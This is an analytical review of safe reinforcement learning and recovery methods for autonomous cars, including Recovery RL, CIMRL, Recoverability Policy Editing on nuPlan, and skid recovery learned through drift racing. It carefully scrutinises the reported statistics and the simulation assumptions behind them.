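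The comparison also favours RUDC in other ways. Its barrier settings came from a search in simulation (for version E, the search picked those with the fewest violations), while all five safe-learning baselines shared one cost limit. The filter is also given the geometry of the vehicles and a model of how they move, which the baselines have to learn. The paper describes no staged violations for pretraining Recovery RL's critic, although pretraining mattered greatly in the original experiments. The learning curves come from three runs, and Recovery RL's success rate had a standard deviation of 14 points in ordinary traffic and 19 in the dense left turn, where it came last, 19 points behind FAC. Even that ranking is therefore less certain than it looks. The results are good evidence that an untuned Recovery RL freezes at junctions, but they reveal little about what a tuned one could do.

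An earlier study from the same group, *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Leng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), shows that a car can drive more safely without driving more slowly. It based the cost signal on whether the predicted paths of two vehicles would collide instead of on how close the vehicles were, so two cars passing in neighbouring lanes added little to it. The method adjusts risky actions in small steps, much as USL does. In left turns it collided in 2.8% of drives, completed 95.8% and froze in 1.4%, compared with 17.4%, 80.4% and 2.2% for a Lagrangian method. When driving straight on, it was slightly faster than the Lagrangian method and collided in 1.6% of drives instead of 11.6%. The study had no recovery baseline, and the 2026 paper does not include this method in its comparison.

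### Choosing among candidate paths

Recovery RL has also reached a company's vehicles in modified form. Booher, Rohanimanesh and colleagues (2024), in *CIMRL*, adapted it at Nuro, a developer of self-driving vehicles, together with one of Recovery RL's original authors. Their system doesn't invent steering commands. A separate model trained on human driving proposes several paths for the next few seconds, and the system chooses one:

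1. The safety critic estimates the risk of every candidate path.
2. The system rules out the paths above the risk threshold.
3. If any remain, the task policy chooses among them.
4. If none remain, the recovery policy chooses from the full set, favouring low risk.

This approach hands over control less readily than Recovery RL, where one risky proposal triggers the switch even if a safe alternative exists. But the recovery policy can choose only from the candidate paths, so it can't stop the car if they all continue through the junction. Booher and colleagues therefore also tested a version with backup plans from a rule-based planner. To avoid abrupt changes near the threshold, they reduce a path's task value as its risk rises, so the task policy favours safer paths before the recovery policy has to act.

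On a public simulator built from recorded traffic, always following the most probable human-like path led to collisions in 41.3% of scenes. CIMRL reduced this to 16.8%, slightly below the 18.0% for a learner that set its own actions. But CIMRL left the road in 21.7% of scenes, compared with 14.2% when always following the most probable path. Booher and colleagues attribute the high rate to the path generator, whose errors in direction build up over time.

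The company's own test used 30,000 difficult scenes. The results set the imitation baseline at 100 for both measures, apparently as a relative scale:

| System | Collisions | Stuck |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 100 | 100 |
| CIMRL | 82 | 55 |
| CIMRL with backup plans | 88 | 17 |

CIMRL improved both safety and progress. Adding the backup plans then cut the share of stuck drives by more than two thirds, but undid about a third of the reduction in collisions. Booher and colleagues suggest that more candidates make exploration harder. The table gives no absolute rates, so collisions could have fallen from 10% to 8.2% or from 1% to 0.82%. The other vehicles in these scenes didn't react, so some of the collisions may have been artefacts of the replay.

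All these figures come from the developer. They compare CIMRL with imitation and with another learner, but not with a version of CIMRL without its recovery policy, so they don't show what recovery contributed. A video in a company article by Booher and colleagues shows the car creeping forward before it crosses a road where the traffic doesn't stop. Creeping is a useful alternative to stopping fully or crossing fully, since it lets other drivers respond. The paper reports that Nuro ran these policies on public roads, but gives no collision or progress figures from there.

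### Recovering from a standstill

If caution can leave a car stuck, the car may also need a way to get moving again. *CRRL* (Fatima, Ellefsen and Moonen, 2026) added a rule-based module to a simulated car that often stalled. The module detects a stall and tries a series of manoeuvres, such as reversing. A recovery counts as successful once the car exceeds 5 km/h, regardless of what happens afterwards.

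Adding the module to a policy that had trained without it lowered the reward in all three test scenarios. On a straight road, the average reward fell from 92 to −44 and the distance covered fell from 36 m to 22 m. After each recovery, the policy repeated the actions that had got the car stuck, and the car went round in a loop.

Fatima and colleagues then trained the policy together with the module and rewarded it for moving off during recovery and for choosing actions with a low predicted risk of collision. With recovery, the share of time spent stalled fell from 67% to 33% at a T-junction but rose from 27% to 40% on the straight road. The success rate of recovery attempts on the straight road was 63% when averaged over episodes and 51% across all attempts. It was 17% at the T-junction and 6% at a roundabout, where there was little room to reverse. Each figure comes from just 20 episodes.

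The loop shows that a takeover helps only if the original policy can continue driving from where the takeover ends. The method in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (2026) checks for this when deciding whether to intervene.

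## Correcting an existing driving policy only where it can be rescued

In *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (November 2026), Guan and Li count a recovery as complete only when the original driving policy can safely take over again. Their method, Recoverability Policy Editing (RPE), leaves the parameters of a finished driving network unchanged. It corrects the network's planned path only when the network alone would eventually fail and a correction can bring the car back to a state the network can handle.

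### Back to what the original policy can handle

The feasible set $\mathcal{F}_\pi$ contains the states from which the original policy $\pi$ stays safe without help, meaning that the car neither collides nor leaves the drivable area. The recoverable set $\mathcal{R}_\pi$ contains the states outside $\mathcal{F}_\pi$ from which some correction can safely return the car to $\mathcal{F}_\pi$ in a finite number of steps.

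If a car approaching a wall at 20 m/s can brake at 8 m/s², but its original policy never brakes harder than 4 m/s², the policy alone needs 50 m to stop. From 40 m away it would hit the wall, but a correction can save the car by braking at 8 m/s² for the first 10 m. That slows the car to 15.5 m/s with 30 m left, just enough for the original policy to stop, so the correction can end while the car is still moving.

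This definition of recoverable is narrower than the usual one, which accepts any safe outcome. Guan and Li illustrate the difference with a simulated motorway that has an on-ramp and a construction zone. The car controls only its sideways speed, and the original policy steers towards the centre of the main road only when the car is already close to it. From some positions on the ramp, a different policy could keep the car safe indefinitely, but no correction could bring it back to the original policy's feasible set. RPE does not intervene in these states, so a real car would need a separate emergency controller for them.

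### Learning the way back

To find the feasible set, the method first marks every currently safe state. It then unmarks each state from which the original policy's next step leads to an unmarked state, and repeats this until nothing changes. After $k$ rounds, the marked states are those from which the policy stays safe for at least $k$ more steps.

A second function, $G$, measures how quickly the car can get back. If the fastest safe return takes $n$ steps, $G$ is $\beta^n$, where $\beta$ is slightly below 1. If no safe return exists, $G$ is 0. The recovery Bellman operator calculates this function one step at a time:

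$$(\mathcal{T}_{\pi,\text{rec}}G)(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s\in\mathcal{F}_\pi\\ 0 & \text{if } s \text{ is unsafe}\\ \beta\,\max_a G(f(s,a)) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $f(s,a)$ is the state that follows action $a$. Each application multiplies the largest error by at most $\beta$, so repeated application converges to the correct $G$ from any first guess. Value spreads backwards from the states that the original policy can handle, whereas in Recovery RL's critic, risk spreads backwards from violations.

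With $\beta=0.99$ and ten decisions a second, the wall example gives these values:

| Distance from the wall | Original policy alone | Hard braking needed first | $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | Stops in time | None | 1 |
| 40 m | Hits the wall | 6 steps | 0.94 |
| 26 m | Hits the wall | 20 steps | 0.82 |
| 24 m | Hits the wall | Too late | 0 |

$G$ changes little between 40 m and 26 m, then drops to 0 within the next 2 m. Neural networks tend to smooth out such sharp drops, so a learned $G$ is likely to be least accurate at the edge of a dead end.

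The discount also favours the quickest safe return over the one with the most room to spare. If a car could return to safety in five steps by passing 10 cm from a cyclist, or in six by passing 2 m away, the five-step route would score higher. Both routes are safe if the predictions are perfect, but the five-step route is much riskier on a real road.

In the driving tests, neural networks estimate both functions. Guan and Li trained the feasibility network on simulated drives by the original policy. If a drive ended without a failure, they labelled all its states safe. Otherwise, they labelled every state up to the failure unsafe. A state half a second before the end of a failure-free drive is therefore labelled safe indefinitely, based on only half a second of further driving. The network also takes its input from the original policy's feature encoder, so if the encoder misses a pedestrian,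 the safety estimate probably won't account for that pedestrian either.

Proximal policy optimization then trains the correction, with a reward of 1 for returning to the feasible set. Training uses only data from periods when the correction is active, so that one controller is not credited with another's actions.

### A gate that opens late and closes later

The edited policy adds a correction $\delta$ to the original output through a gate $g$, which is either 0 or 1:

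$$\pi_r(s)=\pi(s)+g(s)\,\delta(s)$$

The original policy plans a path for the next few seconds. The correction shifts this path forwards, backwards or sideways at points 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 seconds ahead, and fades out before 3 seconds. When the gate is closed, the car follows the original path exactly.

In theory, the gate opens as soon as the car enters the recoverable set and closes when the car returns to the feasible set. In practice, the gate opens when the feasibility estimate $F$ is below 0.3 and $G$ is at least 0.1, and closes when $F$ rises above 0.9. While $F$ is between 0.3 and 0.9, the gate stays as it is. This makes rapid switching less likely than in *SEVI*, which takes control and gives it back at the same thresholds.

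The gate opens late compared with other recovery systems. The training loss makes $F$ an estimate of the probability that the original policy stays safe. If the estimate is accurate, the gate opens only when failure is more than 70% likely, whereas Recovery RL took over at a discounted risk of 5 to 35%. Opening late leaves more ordinary driving unchanged but allows less time for a correction to work. The threshold for $G$ is lenient by comparison. For a return that takes ten steps, a value of 0.1 corresponds to a success probability of about 11%. Guan and Li tested only one set of thresholds, so their results don't show how many failures an earlier takeover would have prevented.

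### Three corrections at a red light

The tests use nuPlan, which combines 1,282 hours of human driving from four cities with a simulator that starts from recorded situations (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024, *Towards learning-based planning*). In one of these situations, the car approaches a red light at 7.7 m/s and slows down. A vehicle coming from the side has stopped to let it pass, but starts moving at 11.3 seconds. Under the original policy, the car brakes harder but collides with it at 14.1 seconds.

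With RPE, the car speeds up instead and gets through. The gate opens three times, for a total of 2.1 seconds:

| Gate open | Situation | Result without this correction |
|---|---|---|
| 9.0–9.9 s | The car is slowing while the side vehicle waits | Collision |
| 11.4–12.3 s | The side vehicle has started moving | Collision |
| 12.9–13.2 s | The side vehicle accelerates | No collision, but the smallest gap shrinks from 0.53 to 0.45 m |

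In these removal tests, Guan and Li kept the other two corrections at their original times, whereas in normal operation the gate could have opened again at another moment. The collisions therefore show that the first two corrections mattered, but not that the complete system would have crashed after missing one.

The second correction also shows an error in the feasibility estimate. The gate closed at 9.9 seconds because $F$ had risen above 0.9, which should mean that the original policy could continue safely without correction. But when Guan and Li removed the second correction, the car crashed. One could treat the side vehicle's start as a new disturbance, which the theory allows, but then "safe for ever" means only "safe until another driver does something unexpected", which may happen within a second or two at a junction.

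Accelerating towards a red light is also a questionable way to make a car safer. Guan and Li count collisions and departures from the drivable area as unsafe, but not red-light violations, and the closed-loop metrics that Karnchanachari and colleagues list don't include red lights either. Guan and Li don't report whether the car crossed the stop line on red.

### From 244 failures to 140

Guan and Li then ran 1,708 nuPlan scenarios, including many rare and hazardous ones. The original policy, which they don't name, failed in 244 of them. For comparison, they retrained all of the policy's parameters with reinforcement learning on the same training scenarios they used for RPE.

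| | Original policy | RPE | Full retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originally unsafe, still unsafe | 244 | 127 | 133 |
| Originally safe, now unsafe | – | 13 | 593 |
| All unsafe scenarios | 244 (14.3%) | 140 (8.2%) | 726 (42.5%) |

RPE repaired 117 of the 244 unsafe scenarios (48.0%) and kept 1,451 of the 1,464 safe scenarios safe (99.1%). Full retraining repaired 111 unsafe scenarios (45.5%) but kept only 59.5% of the safe ones safe.

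RPE reduced safety incidents by 42.6%, from 244 to 140, while full retraining nearly tripled them. The abstract gives RPE's reduction as 48%, but that figure leaves out the 13 scenarios that became unsafe.

The benefit of RPE depends on how often the original policy fails. At the same repair and damage rates, RPE would cause as many failures as it prevented for a policy that failed in 1.8% of scenarios, and more than it prevented for a policy that failed less often. The gate would probably open less often in easier traffic, which would lower this threshold, but a car fit for public roads should fail far less often than 1.8% of the time.

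With RPE, the average overall driving score and its components changed by less than 0.5 points out of 100 in the originally safe scenarios. Full retraining made the car more efficient there but clearly lowered its scores for risk, comfort and compliance. RPE's averages are stable partly because the gate opened in only 5.8% of these scenarios, for 1.2% of the total time. If a 0.5-point change came entirely from the scenarios where the gate opened, the average change in those would be 8.6 points.

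That 5.8% is about 85 scenarios. The 13 new failures must be among them, since elsewhere the car followed the original policy exactly. Unnecessary interventions therefore led to failure in about 15% of the scenarios where they occurred.

In the originally unsafe group, the gate opened in 82.8% of the scenarios, or about 202. With 117 repairs, the correction rescued at most 58% of the scenarios in which it acted. If all the repairs were among these, the gate never opened in about 42 of the remaining failures and opened in about 85. Keeping the gate closed may have been correct in some of the 42, if the car was already in a dead end, but Guan and Li don't sort the failures by cause.

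The corrections were also longer than the red-light example suggests. In the originally unsafe scenarios, the gate was open 39% of the time. A nuPlan scenario lasts 15 seconds, according to *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023), so this is about six seconds per scenario.

### Why safety retraining forgets

A driving network uses the same parameters in every situation, so an update that makes the car faster at one junction can change its behaviour at many others, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Guan and Li's retrained policy was especially prone to this because its training scenarios were all ones in which the original policy had failed, and they did not show which behaviour to keep. Guan and Li mention common remedies, such as mixing in the original training objective or penalising departures from the original model, but did not test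 any.

Another remedy is to keep some of the original data when retraining. In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) retrained driving models on a mix of original data and reconstructed street scenes in which a pedestrian steps out from behind a vehicle. They accepted a retrained version only if its error on ordinary driving was at most 10% above the original model's.

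Retraining of this kind raised the collision-free rate of one model, ReCogDrive, from 39.0% to 76.5% in the pedestrian scenes, with almost no unnecessary braking in matching scenes without a pedestrian. When Luo and colleagues left these matching scenes out of the training data, the rate reached 94.4%, but only because the model braked indiscriminately. RPE's advantage over a well-designed retraining method is therefore probably much smaller than its advantage over the method it was tested against.

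Including old data in fine-tuning doesn't guarantee a large improvement, though. In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), fine-tuning a planner on a mix of old data and newly generated dangerous scenarios reduced its failure rate in such scenarios only from 36.8% to 34.0%.

Forgetting also occurs in imitation learning. In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) updated two nuPlan planners by imitation on seven groups of recordings in sequence. They then used 56 scenarios to compare each updated planner with the one it would replace. Before the updates, PlanTF passed 32 of these scenarios and Diffusion Planner passed 48. The table shows how many of those passes each planner lost and how many earlier failures became passes.

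| What the update changed | PlanTF | Diffusion Planner |
|---|---|---|
| All parameters | 19 / 4 | 14 / 3 |
| Small added layers only | 12 / 4 | 28 / 2 |
| Added layers, with some earlier samples repeated | 9 / 5 | 1 / 2 |

No update in their main set of 24 runs measurably improved on the original planner in closed-loop driving. The updates in the second row are the most relevant to RPE because they also left the original network frozen. Diffusion Planner still lost 28 of its 48 passes, since the added layers affected its output in every situation. Freezing the original parameters is therefore not enough to preserve behaviour, and RPE also needs its gate, which removes the correction completely during ordinary driving.

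*Reinforced Refinement with Self-Aware Expansion for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives more direct evidence for switching. Its system adds layers trained on the hardest cases to a general driving policy, and returns to the general policy when a situation looks unlike those cases. On a 100-point benchmark, the switch raised the score from 89.7 to 91.6. However, this switch depends on whether the situation resembles the added layers' training cases, whereas RPE's depends on whether the original policy is about to fail.

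In *MindDrive* (2025), a driving model did best after two rounds of online reinforcement learning. Further rounds cut its success rate from 55.1% to 45.1%, which the paper attributes to forgetting.

### What the proof covers

Guan and Li prove that their procedure finds the fastest safe way back from every recoverable state, and that the car stays safe as long as every disturbance leaves it in a feasible or recoverable state. Both results assume deterministic dynamics, in which taking the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state. They also require exact versions of $\mathcal{F}_\pi$ and $G$, and a correction that can produce the best action in every state.

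The tested system meets none of these conditions exactly. Its networks estimate both functions from drives of limited length, and its correction can only shift four points on a planned path. Other drivers also make choices that the current state doesn't determine.

The 127 unrepaired scenarios don't contradict the proof, which doesn't cover dead ends or wrong estimates. But the proof also gives no way to calculate how much safety is lost when $F$ is wrong in, say, 5% of states, so the evidence that RPE is safe as tested comes from the simulation results rather than the theorem. Goodall and Belardinelli's shields do limit the risk of each step, but they work only for much smaller problems.

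While the gate is closed, the output is identical to the original policy's, however poor the approximate estimates are. The estimates affect only when the gate opens and what the correction does.

### Traffic that replays and traffic that reacts

nuPlan can either replay the recorded traffic or let other vehicles react (Karnchanachari et al.). Reactive vehicles follow their lane and use a simple car-following formula to brake for traffic ahead, while pedestrians and cyclists still move as recorded. Guan and Li used replay for the red-light case but don't state which mode they used for the 1,708 scenarios.

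In the red-light case, replay may have created the danger. The side vehicle's driver set off in response to the recorded car, but the simulated car may have been somewhere else by then. A real driver who saw a car still approaching might have waited, and the original policy would then have needed no rescue.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AETHER*, measured how much replay can distort collision counts. They ran four driving models through 656 episodes, once with replayed traffic and once with vehicles that could brake. Collisions that were not the model's fault fell from 195, or 63% of all collisions in replay, to 9 when traffic could react. Almost all of those in replay were rear-end collisions. Collisions that were the model's fault rose from 113 to 139, a change that could be due to chance.

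If Guan and Li used replay throughout and counted every collision, some of their 244 failures are probably artefacts too. RPE would then be credited with avoiding vehicles that would have braked in reality. The share of artefacts is likely to be smaller than in *AETHER*, where 39 to 47% of replayed episodes ended in a collision, compared with a failure rate of 14% in Guan and Li's study. Some of RPE's 13 new failures could also be artefacts, so it is unclear whether reactive traffic would make the 42.6% reduction larger or smaller.

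A reactive simulation can also be unrealistic. In *nuPlan-R* (2025), human drivers' recorded routes scored only 75.9 out of 100 when the surrounding vehicles used the car-following formula, but 94.3 when a learned model of human driving controlled them. Switching to the learned model also raised Diffusion Planner's score from 83.2 to 88.5.

On another set of scenarios, *CaRL* (2025) reports that the same planner scored 90 points in replayed traffic and 83 in traffic controlled by the car-following formula. It attributes such drops to training planners in traffic that doesn't react. RPE's correction could have the same weakness if it learned from replayed traffic.

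## Regaining control of a skidding car

The driving systems described so far assume that a car goes roughly where its controller steers it, but on ice or standing water it may not. In *Race to Recovery*, Ilie, Cabral and Givigi (2026) trained a policy to regain control in such conditions by teaching it to race first. They tested it in simulation and on a small real car.

### How a car loses its grip

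Sideslip is the angle between the direction a car points and the direction it travels. A car that moves forwards at 20 m/s while sliding sideways at 5 m/s has a sideslip of about 14°. The yaw rate is how fast the car turns about a vertical axis. A car that takes ten seconds to drive halfway round a circle has a yaw rate of 18° per second. In ordinary driving, sideslip stays small and the yaw rate matches the curve of the road, but both grow when the car spins.

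A tyre produces sideways force when it points slightly away from its direction of travel. As this angle increases, the force rises, peaks near the limit of friction, and then falls as the tyre begins to slide. A tyre beyond this peak is said to be saturated.

Braking and accelerating use the same grip that a tyre needs for cornering. If a tyre can produce 5,000 N in total and braking takes 4,000 N, at most 3,000 N remains for cornering, because the two forces combine like the shorter sides of a right-angled triangle. When the rear tyres lose their grip, the back of the car swings out, which drivers call oversteer.

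Electronic stability control (ESC) is the standard defence against skidding. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, made it compulsory for new light vehicles in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems; Controls and Displays* (2007). ESC uses the car's speed, steering angle and sideways acceleration to calculate how fast it should be turning (its yaw rate). If the car is turning faster than that, ESC briefly brakes the outer front wheel, which pulls the nose back, and reduces engine power. According to the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Life-saving benefits of ESC continue to accrue*, ESC roughly halves the risk of a fatal single-vehicle crash.

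Electronic stability control (ESC) is meant to prevent skids. NHTSA says it helps a vehicle that is "beginning to lose" stability, and notes that it cannot increase the available traction. The official test also starts with a stable car. In Transport Canada's *Technical Standards Document No. 126, Revision 3* (2025), which follows the US rule, the car coasts at 80 km/h on a dry surface while a machine swings the steering wheel one way, then the other, then back to straight. One second after the wheel returns to straight, the yaw rate must be no more than 35% of its peak, and after 1.75 seconds no more than 20%.

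Lee and Kong (2025), in *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance*, write that electronic stability control (ESC) can't recover a car that is already oversteering, because it adjusts the wheel forces and doesn't steer. That is probably too strong, since a car passes the official ESC test by stopping a rotation that has begun. However, the test doesn't show whether ESC could recover a car from a long slide on ice.

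Rally drivers can control a car in such a slide. Pressing the accelerator uses up grip at the driven rear tyres, so the back swings out further. Steering into the skid reduces the sideways force at the front, which slows the rotation. By balancing the two, a driver can hold a drift, a deliberate slide with a large sideslip. The balance is unstable, so the driver has to keep correcting it. In *Enhanced Active Safety Through Integrated Autonomous Drifting and Direct Yaw Moment Control*, Stano, Tavernini and colleagues (2024) point out that production systems keep sideslip low because an average driver can manage the car at low sideslip. An automated driver may not need that restriction.

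### When a car counts as recovered

Earlier studies defined success differently. Yin, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Self-learning drift control of automated vehicles beyond handling limit after rear-end collision*, trained a simulated car to steady itself after another vehicle hit it from behind. According to Ilie and colleagues, that study counted an attempt as a success when the car came to a stop. Lee and Kong required a sideslip below 1° for 100 time steps (five seconds in their simulator) and counted a sideslip above 37° as a spin. The success rates are not comparable, because a car that spun round and stopped facing backwards could count as a success in the first study and a failure in the second.

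Ilie and colleagues started from the physics. A car driving straight ahead, with no sideslip and no yaw rate, is in a stable equilibrium, meaning that small disturbances die out. They count a car as recovered when it is close to this state and also lined up with its lane. It has to meet seven conditions at the same moment:

| Quantity | Largest value allowed |
|---|---|
| Steering angle | 10° |
| Sideslip | 4° |
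| Yaw rate | 10° per second |
| Rate of change of sideslip | about 400° per second |
| Rate of change of yaw rate | about 1,000° per second, per second |
| Angle between car and lane | 5° |
| Distance from the centre of the lane | 1.1 m |

The car must also stay within 1.1 m of the centre throughout the attempt. The conditions don't include speed, so the car can recover while still moving fast.

The limits on the two rates of change are meant to exclude cars that only pass through the safe range on their way into another skid, but they are too loose to do this well. At the permitted rate, sideslip could go from −4° to +4° in 0.02 seconds, and the car would count as recovered in between. Lee and Kong's five-second rule is much stricter in this respect, although it doesn't check the yaw rate or the car's alignment with the road. Ilie and colleagues treat the thresholds as design choices, so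 other groups would have to use the same values for their results to be comparable.

### Learning to race, then to recover

A racing driver in a drift and a driver who has lost control face similar physics, with saturated tyres, a large sideslip and a high yaw rate. Ilie and colleagues therefore expected a policy that had learned to race by drifting to recover better than one that had only practised recovery. They gave both tasks the same inputs and outputs. The policy receives the car's motion, its position and heading relative to the road, and the shape of the road ahead. It sets a steering angle and a speed 100 times a second. Training had three stages:

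1. **Racing.** Proximal policy optimization rewarded progress along a simulated track and penalised leaving it. Nothing in the reward mentioned drifting, but the policy discovered that drifting was the fastest way through the slippery corners. This stage took 120 million steps, or about two weeks of simulated driving.
2. **Transfer.** Ilie and colleagues kept the network that chooses actions and discarded the one that predicts future reward, since its predictions were about racing. They also made the policy's actions more random, so that it would try new movements instead of repeating its racing habits.
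3. **Recovery.** The policy practised for another 50 million steps on a straight lane. Each attempt started with a sideslip of up to 20°, a yaw rate of up to 45° per second and a heading up to 45° off. Recovering earned 100 points, leaving the lane cost 50, and every step cost 0.01.

The penalty per step is only a weak incentive to recover quickly, because a one-second delay subtracts just 1 point. Discounting is a stronger incentive, as in *SafeExplorer*. With the software's default discount factor of 0.99, a 100-point reward for recovery is worth only about 37 points if it comes a second later.

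### 294 simulated skids

Ilie and colleagues compared the result with two conventional controllers. The Stanley path tracker is a simple steering rule that corrects the car's heading and its distance from the path. Model predictive control uses a model of the car to replan at every step, as Recovery RL's planner does. They also tested versions of their own policy with parts of the training left out. Every controller faced the same 294 starts:

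| Controller | Starts recovered | Recovery rate | Gain over Stanley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanley path tracker | 38 | 12.9% | – |
| Model predictive control | 43 | 14.6% | 13.2% |
| Recovery training only | 94 | 32.0% | 147.4% |
| Racing training only | 95 | 32.3% | 150.0% |
| Racing, then recovery | 109 | 37.1% | 186.8% |

The paper's headline figure of 186.8% is the relative gain of 109 recoveries over 38. The recovery rates differ by 24 percentage points.

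The transferred policy recovered from 109 of 294 starts (37.1%) in a deliberately extreme test. Ilie and colleagues widened the range of starts until no controller could recover from the worst ones, though nobody knows how many are unrecoverable. The fastest starts rotate at 745° per second, or more than two full turns a second, and the largest sideslip is almost 80°. At least 110 starts are recoverable, since the Stanley controller recovered from one that the transferred policy didn't. Two starts have no sideslip, yaw rate or heading error, so they meet all seven conditions for recovery before the controller does anything.

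The recovery rates and the relative gain therefore depend heavily on which starts the test includes. If the grid had contained another 100 starts that every controller could handle, the totals would have been 209 and 138, and the gain would have shrunk to 51%. Another 100 starts that no controller could handle would have left the gain at 186.8% but lowered both recovery rates.

Whether racing first is worthwhile depends on its gain over recovery training alone, which was 15 starts, or 16%. Ilie and colleagues also tested whether recovery-only training on a wider range of skids would do as well. It did not. Two versions with more extreme starts recovered from 87 and 92 states, slightly fewer than the original 94. But the paper gives one result per policy and no variation between training runs, so chance in training could account for part of the 15-start lead. Chance is unlikely to explain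 the 71-start lead over Stanley.

The pattern of successes also supports the racing explanation. Stanley recovered almost only when the car was already correcting itself, with its rotation reducing its sideslip. The policy trained only on racing also recovered from many starts in which the car's rotation was increasing its sideslip, while recovery-only training did poorly on these starts. Racing drivers face the same situation at the end of a drift, and the policy used the same exit manoeuvre on the straight lane.

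### A 1:10-scale car on a slippery floor

For the physical test, Ilie and colleagues used an F1TENTH, a one-tenth-scale model racing car. They fitted 3D-printed covers to its tyres and ran it on a smooth epoxy floor so that it would skid at low speed.

A policy trained in a simulator can fail on a real car if the simulated tyres or motors behave differently. To reduce this risk, Ilie and colleagues drove the car by remote control, recorded its motion, and adjusted 29 simulator settings until the simulator reproduced short stretches of the recording. They also modelled the delay between a command and the car's response. They varied the least certain settings and the most influential tyre settings between training episodes, typically by about 5%, so that the policy would not rely on exact values. Then they repeated all the training, starting with racing, in the adjusted simulator.

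Each run started with the car replaying recorded commands that sent it into a skid. The controller then took over. The table gives the typical size of each skid and the share of runs in which the car recovered.

| Start | Sideslip | Yaw rate | Speed | Stanley | Transferred policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 6° | 45°/s | 3.9 m/s | 70% (21 of 30) | 100% (30 of 30) |
| Medium | 19° | 92°/s | 3.5 m/s | 13.3% (4 of 30) | 96.6% (28 of 29) |
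| Hard | 28° | 120°/s | 3.2 m/s | 0% (0 of 30) | 50% (15 of 30) |

The results cover 179 runs, because one of the planned 180 produced corrupted data. The differences on the medium and hard starts are far too large to be due to chance. The 50% success rate is less precise, since 15 successes in 30 runs are compatible with a true rate from about a third to two thirds.

The rates are higher than in simulation mainly because the skids were milder. Even from the hard start, the car typically rotated at less than half of 248° per second, the lowest non-zero yaw rate in the simulated grid. Ilie and colleagues also chose the three starts so that the controllers would sometimes succeed and sometimes fail. The results therefore show which of the two controllers did better from these starts, but not how often either would recover a car from a typical skid.

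### Recovery times that leave out the failures

In simulation, the transferred policy took 0.740 seconds to recover on average, and the Stanley controller took 0.789. These averages cover different starts because each includes only that controller's successes. Stanley recovered from 38 starts, most of them easy. The policy's average also includes 72 starts from which Stanley failed to recover, which took the policy 0.942 seconds on average.

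On the starts that Stanley could handle, the policy averaged 0.347 seconds against Stanley's 0.789, so it was more than twice as fast. (The policy recovered from 37 of these 38 starts. The missing one would have had to take Stanley about 17 seconds to explain the difference.)

On the real car, the same bias makes Stanley look faster than the policy. From the medium start, Stanley averaged 0.610 seconds and the policy 0.709, but Stanley's average covers only its four successful runs. The skid varied from run to run, and those four were probably among the mildest. One remedy is to count each failed run as infinitely long and compare medians. The policy's median is just over 0.7 seconds, while Stanley has no finite median because it failed in more than half of its runs.

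Selection also complicates the comparison with recovery-only training, which averaged 0.450 seconds over all its successes. On the starts that Stanley could handle, the recovery-only policy was no faster than the transferred policy (0.352 against 0.347 seconds). On the others it averaged 0.511 seconds against 0.942, and Ilie and colleagues conclude that training on racing first makes recovery somewhat slower. But these averages cover 58 starts for the recovery-only policy and 72 for the transferred one. If the transferred policy recovered from the same 58 starts just as quickly, its other 14 recoveries would have to average 2.7 seconds to produce the reported figure. Some hard recoveries may well be that slow, so a comparison on shared starts is needed here too.

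### How far the tests are from a road

The small car had a lot of room, with a lane 2.2 m wide, equivalent to 22 m at full scale, or about six ordinary lanes. On a narrow road, some of the successful drifts might have taken the car off the road. Its speed was also modest. Sliding distance grows with the square of speed, so on an equally slippery surface a model car at 3.5 m/s slides about as many car lengths as a full-size car at 11 m/s, or 40 km/h.

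The lane was also straight and empty, so the policy never had to choose between ending the skid and avoiding another vehicle. An external motion-capture system measured the car's position 200 times a second. A production car would have to estimate its sideslip from noisier onboard sensors.

The baseline controllers were also limited. Stanley only steers and holds its starting speed, so it could not brake. The model predictive controller used a tyre model with only sideways forces, so it left out the trade-off between acceleration and cornering grip that drifting relies on. Ilie and colleagues say they do not claim to beat the best controllers capable of drifting, and on the real car they compared their method only with Stanley. None of the comparisons includes a production ESC system.

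The experiments also did not test the hand-overs at the start and end of a recovery. The policy took control at a fixed point in each run, so no safety critic had to detect the skid. After recovering, the car braked to a halt instead of returning control to an ordinary driving policy. In Guan and Li's terms, nobody has checked whether the original policy could have continued safely from there.

### Other cars that drift to safety

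Lee and Kong's test resembles real traffic more closely, although it took place in simulation. A sideways kick to the rear sent a full-size car into a skid at 70 km/h on a surface with 40% of normal friction. Up to two obstacles stood 30 to 70 m ahead on a three-lane road. The car had to regain grip without hitting them or leaving the road.

Lee and Kong's policy learned partly from 21 minutes of driving by a person who usually failed at the task. It copied the driver's action only where it estimated that action to be better than the one it would have chosen. It succeeded in 81.8% of 500 simulated attempts, compared with about 15% for the human driver and 34.6% for the best rival learning method. With a real steering mechanism connected to the simulator, the rate was 78.2%. Lee and Kong judged that 87 of the 91 failures in the purely simulated test were physically unavoidable. The success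 rate without those 87 is 99.0%, but this figure depends on their judgement.

Two conventional controllers, given 100 of the policy's recorded paths to follow, completed 71 and 47 of them. All 100 paths came from the policy's successes, so this comparison has its own selection problem and could not reveal a case where a conventional controller would have succeeded and the policy failed.

Other groups have used drifting for different emergencies. After about 60,000 training iterations, Yin and colleagues' policy returned the struck car to its original lane in a variety of simulated rear-end collisions. Stano and colleagues used model predictive control to make a simulated car drift at a junction to turn more tightly around another vehicle. This is avoidance rather than recovery, since the car is under control when the manoeuvre begins. Li, Zhang and Lin demonstrated a drifting U-turn on a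 real vehicle in 2023 to avoid a head-on collision, but Ilie and colleagues note that the method has to compute its path in advance, which a driver in an unexpected skid cannot do. *Sideslip-Conditioned Drift Trajectory Planning with Flow Matching and Control Barrier Functions* (Lee and Kong, 2026) presents a planner that produces a drift with a requested peak sideslip, with an average error of 1.2°.

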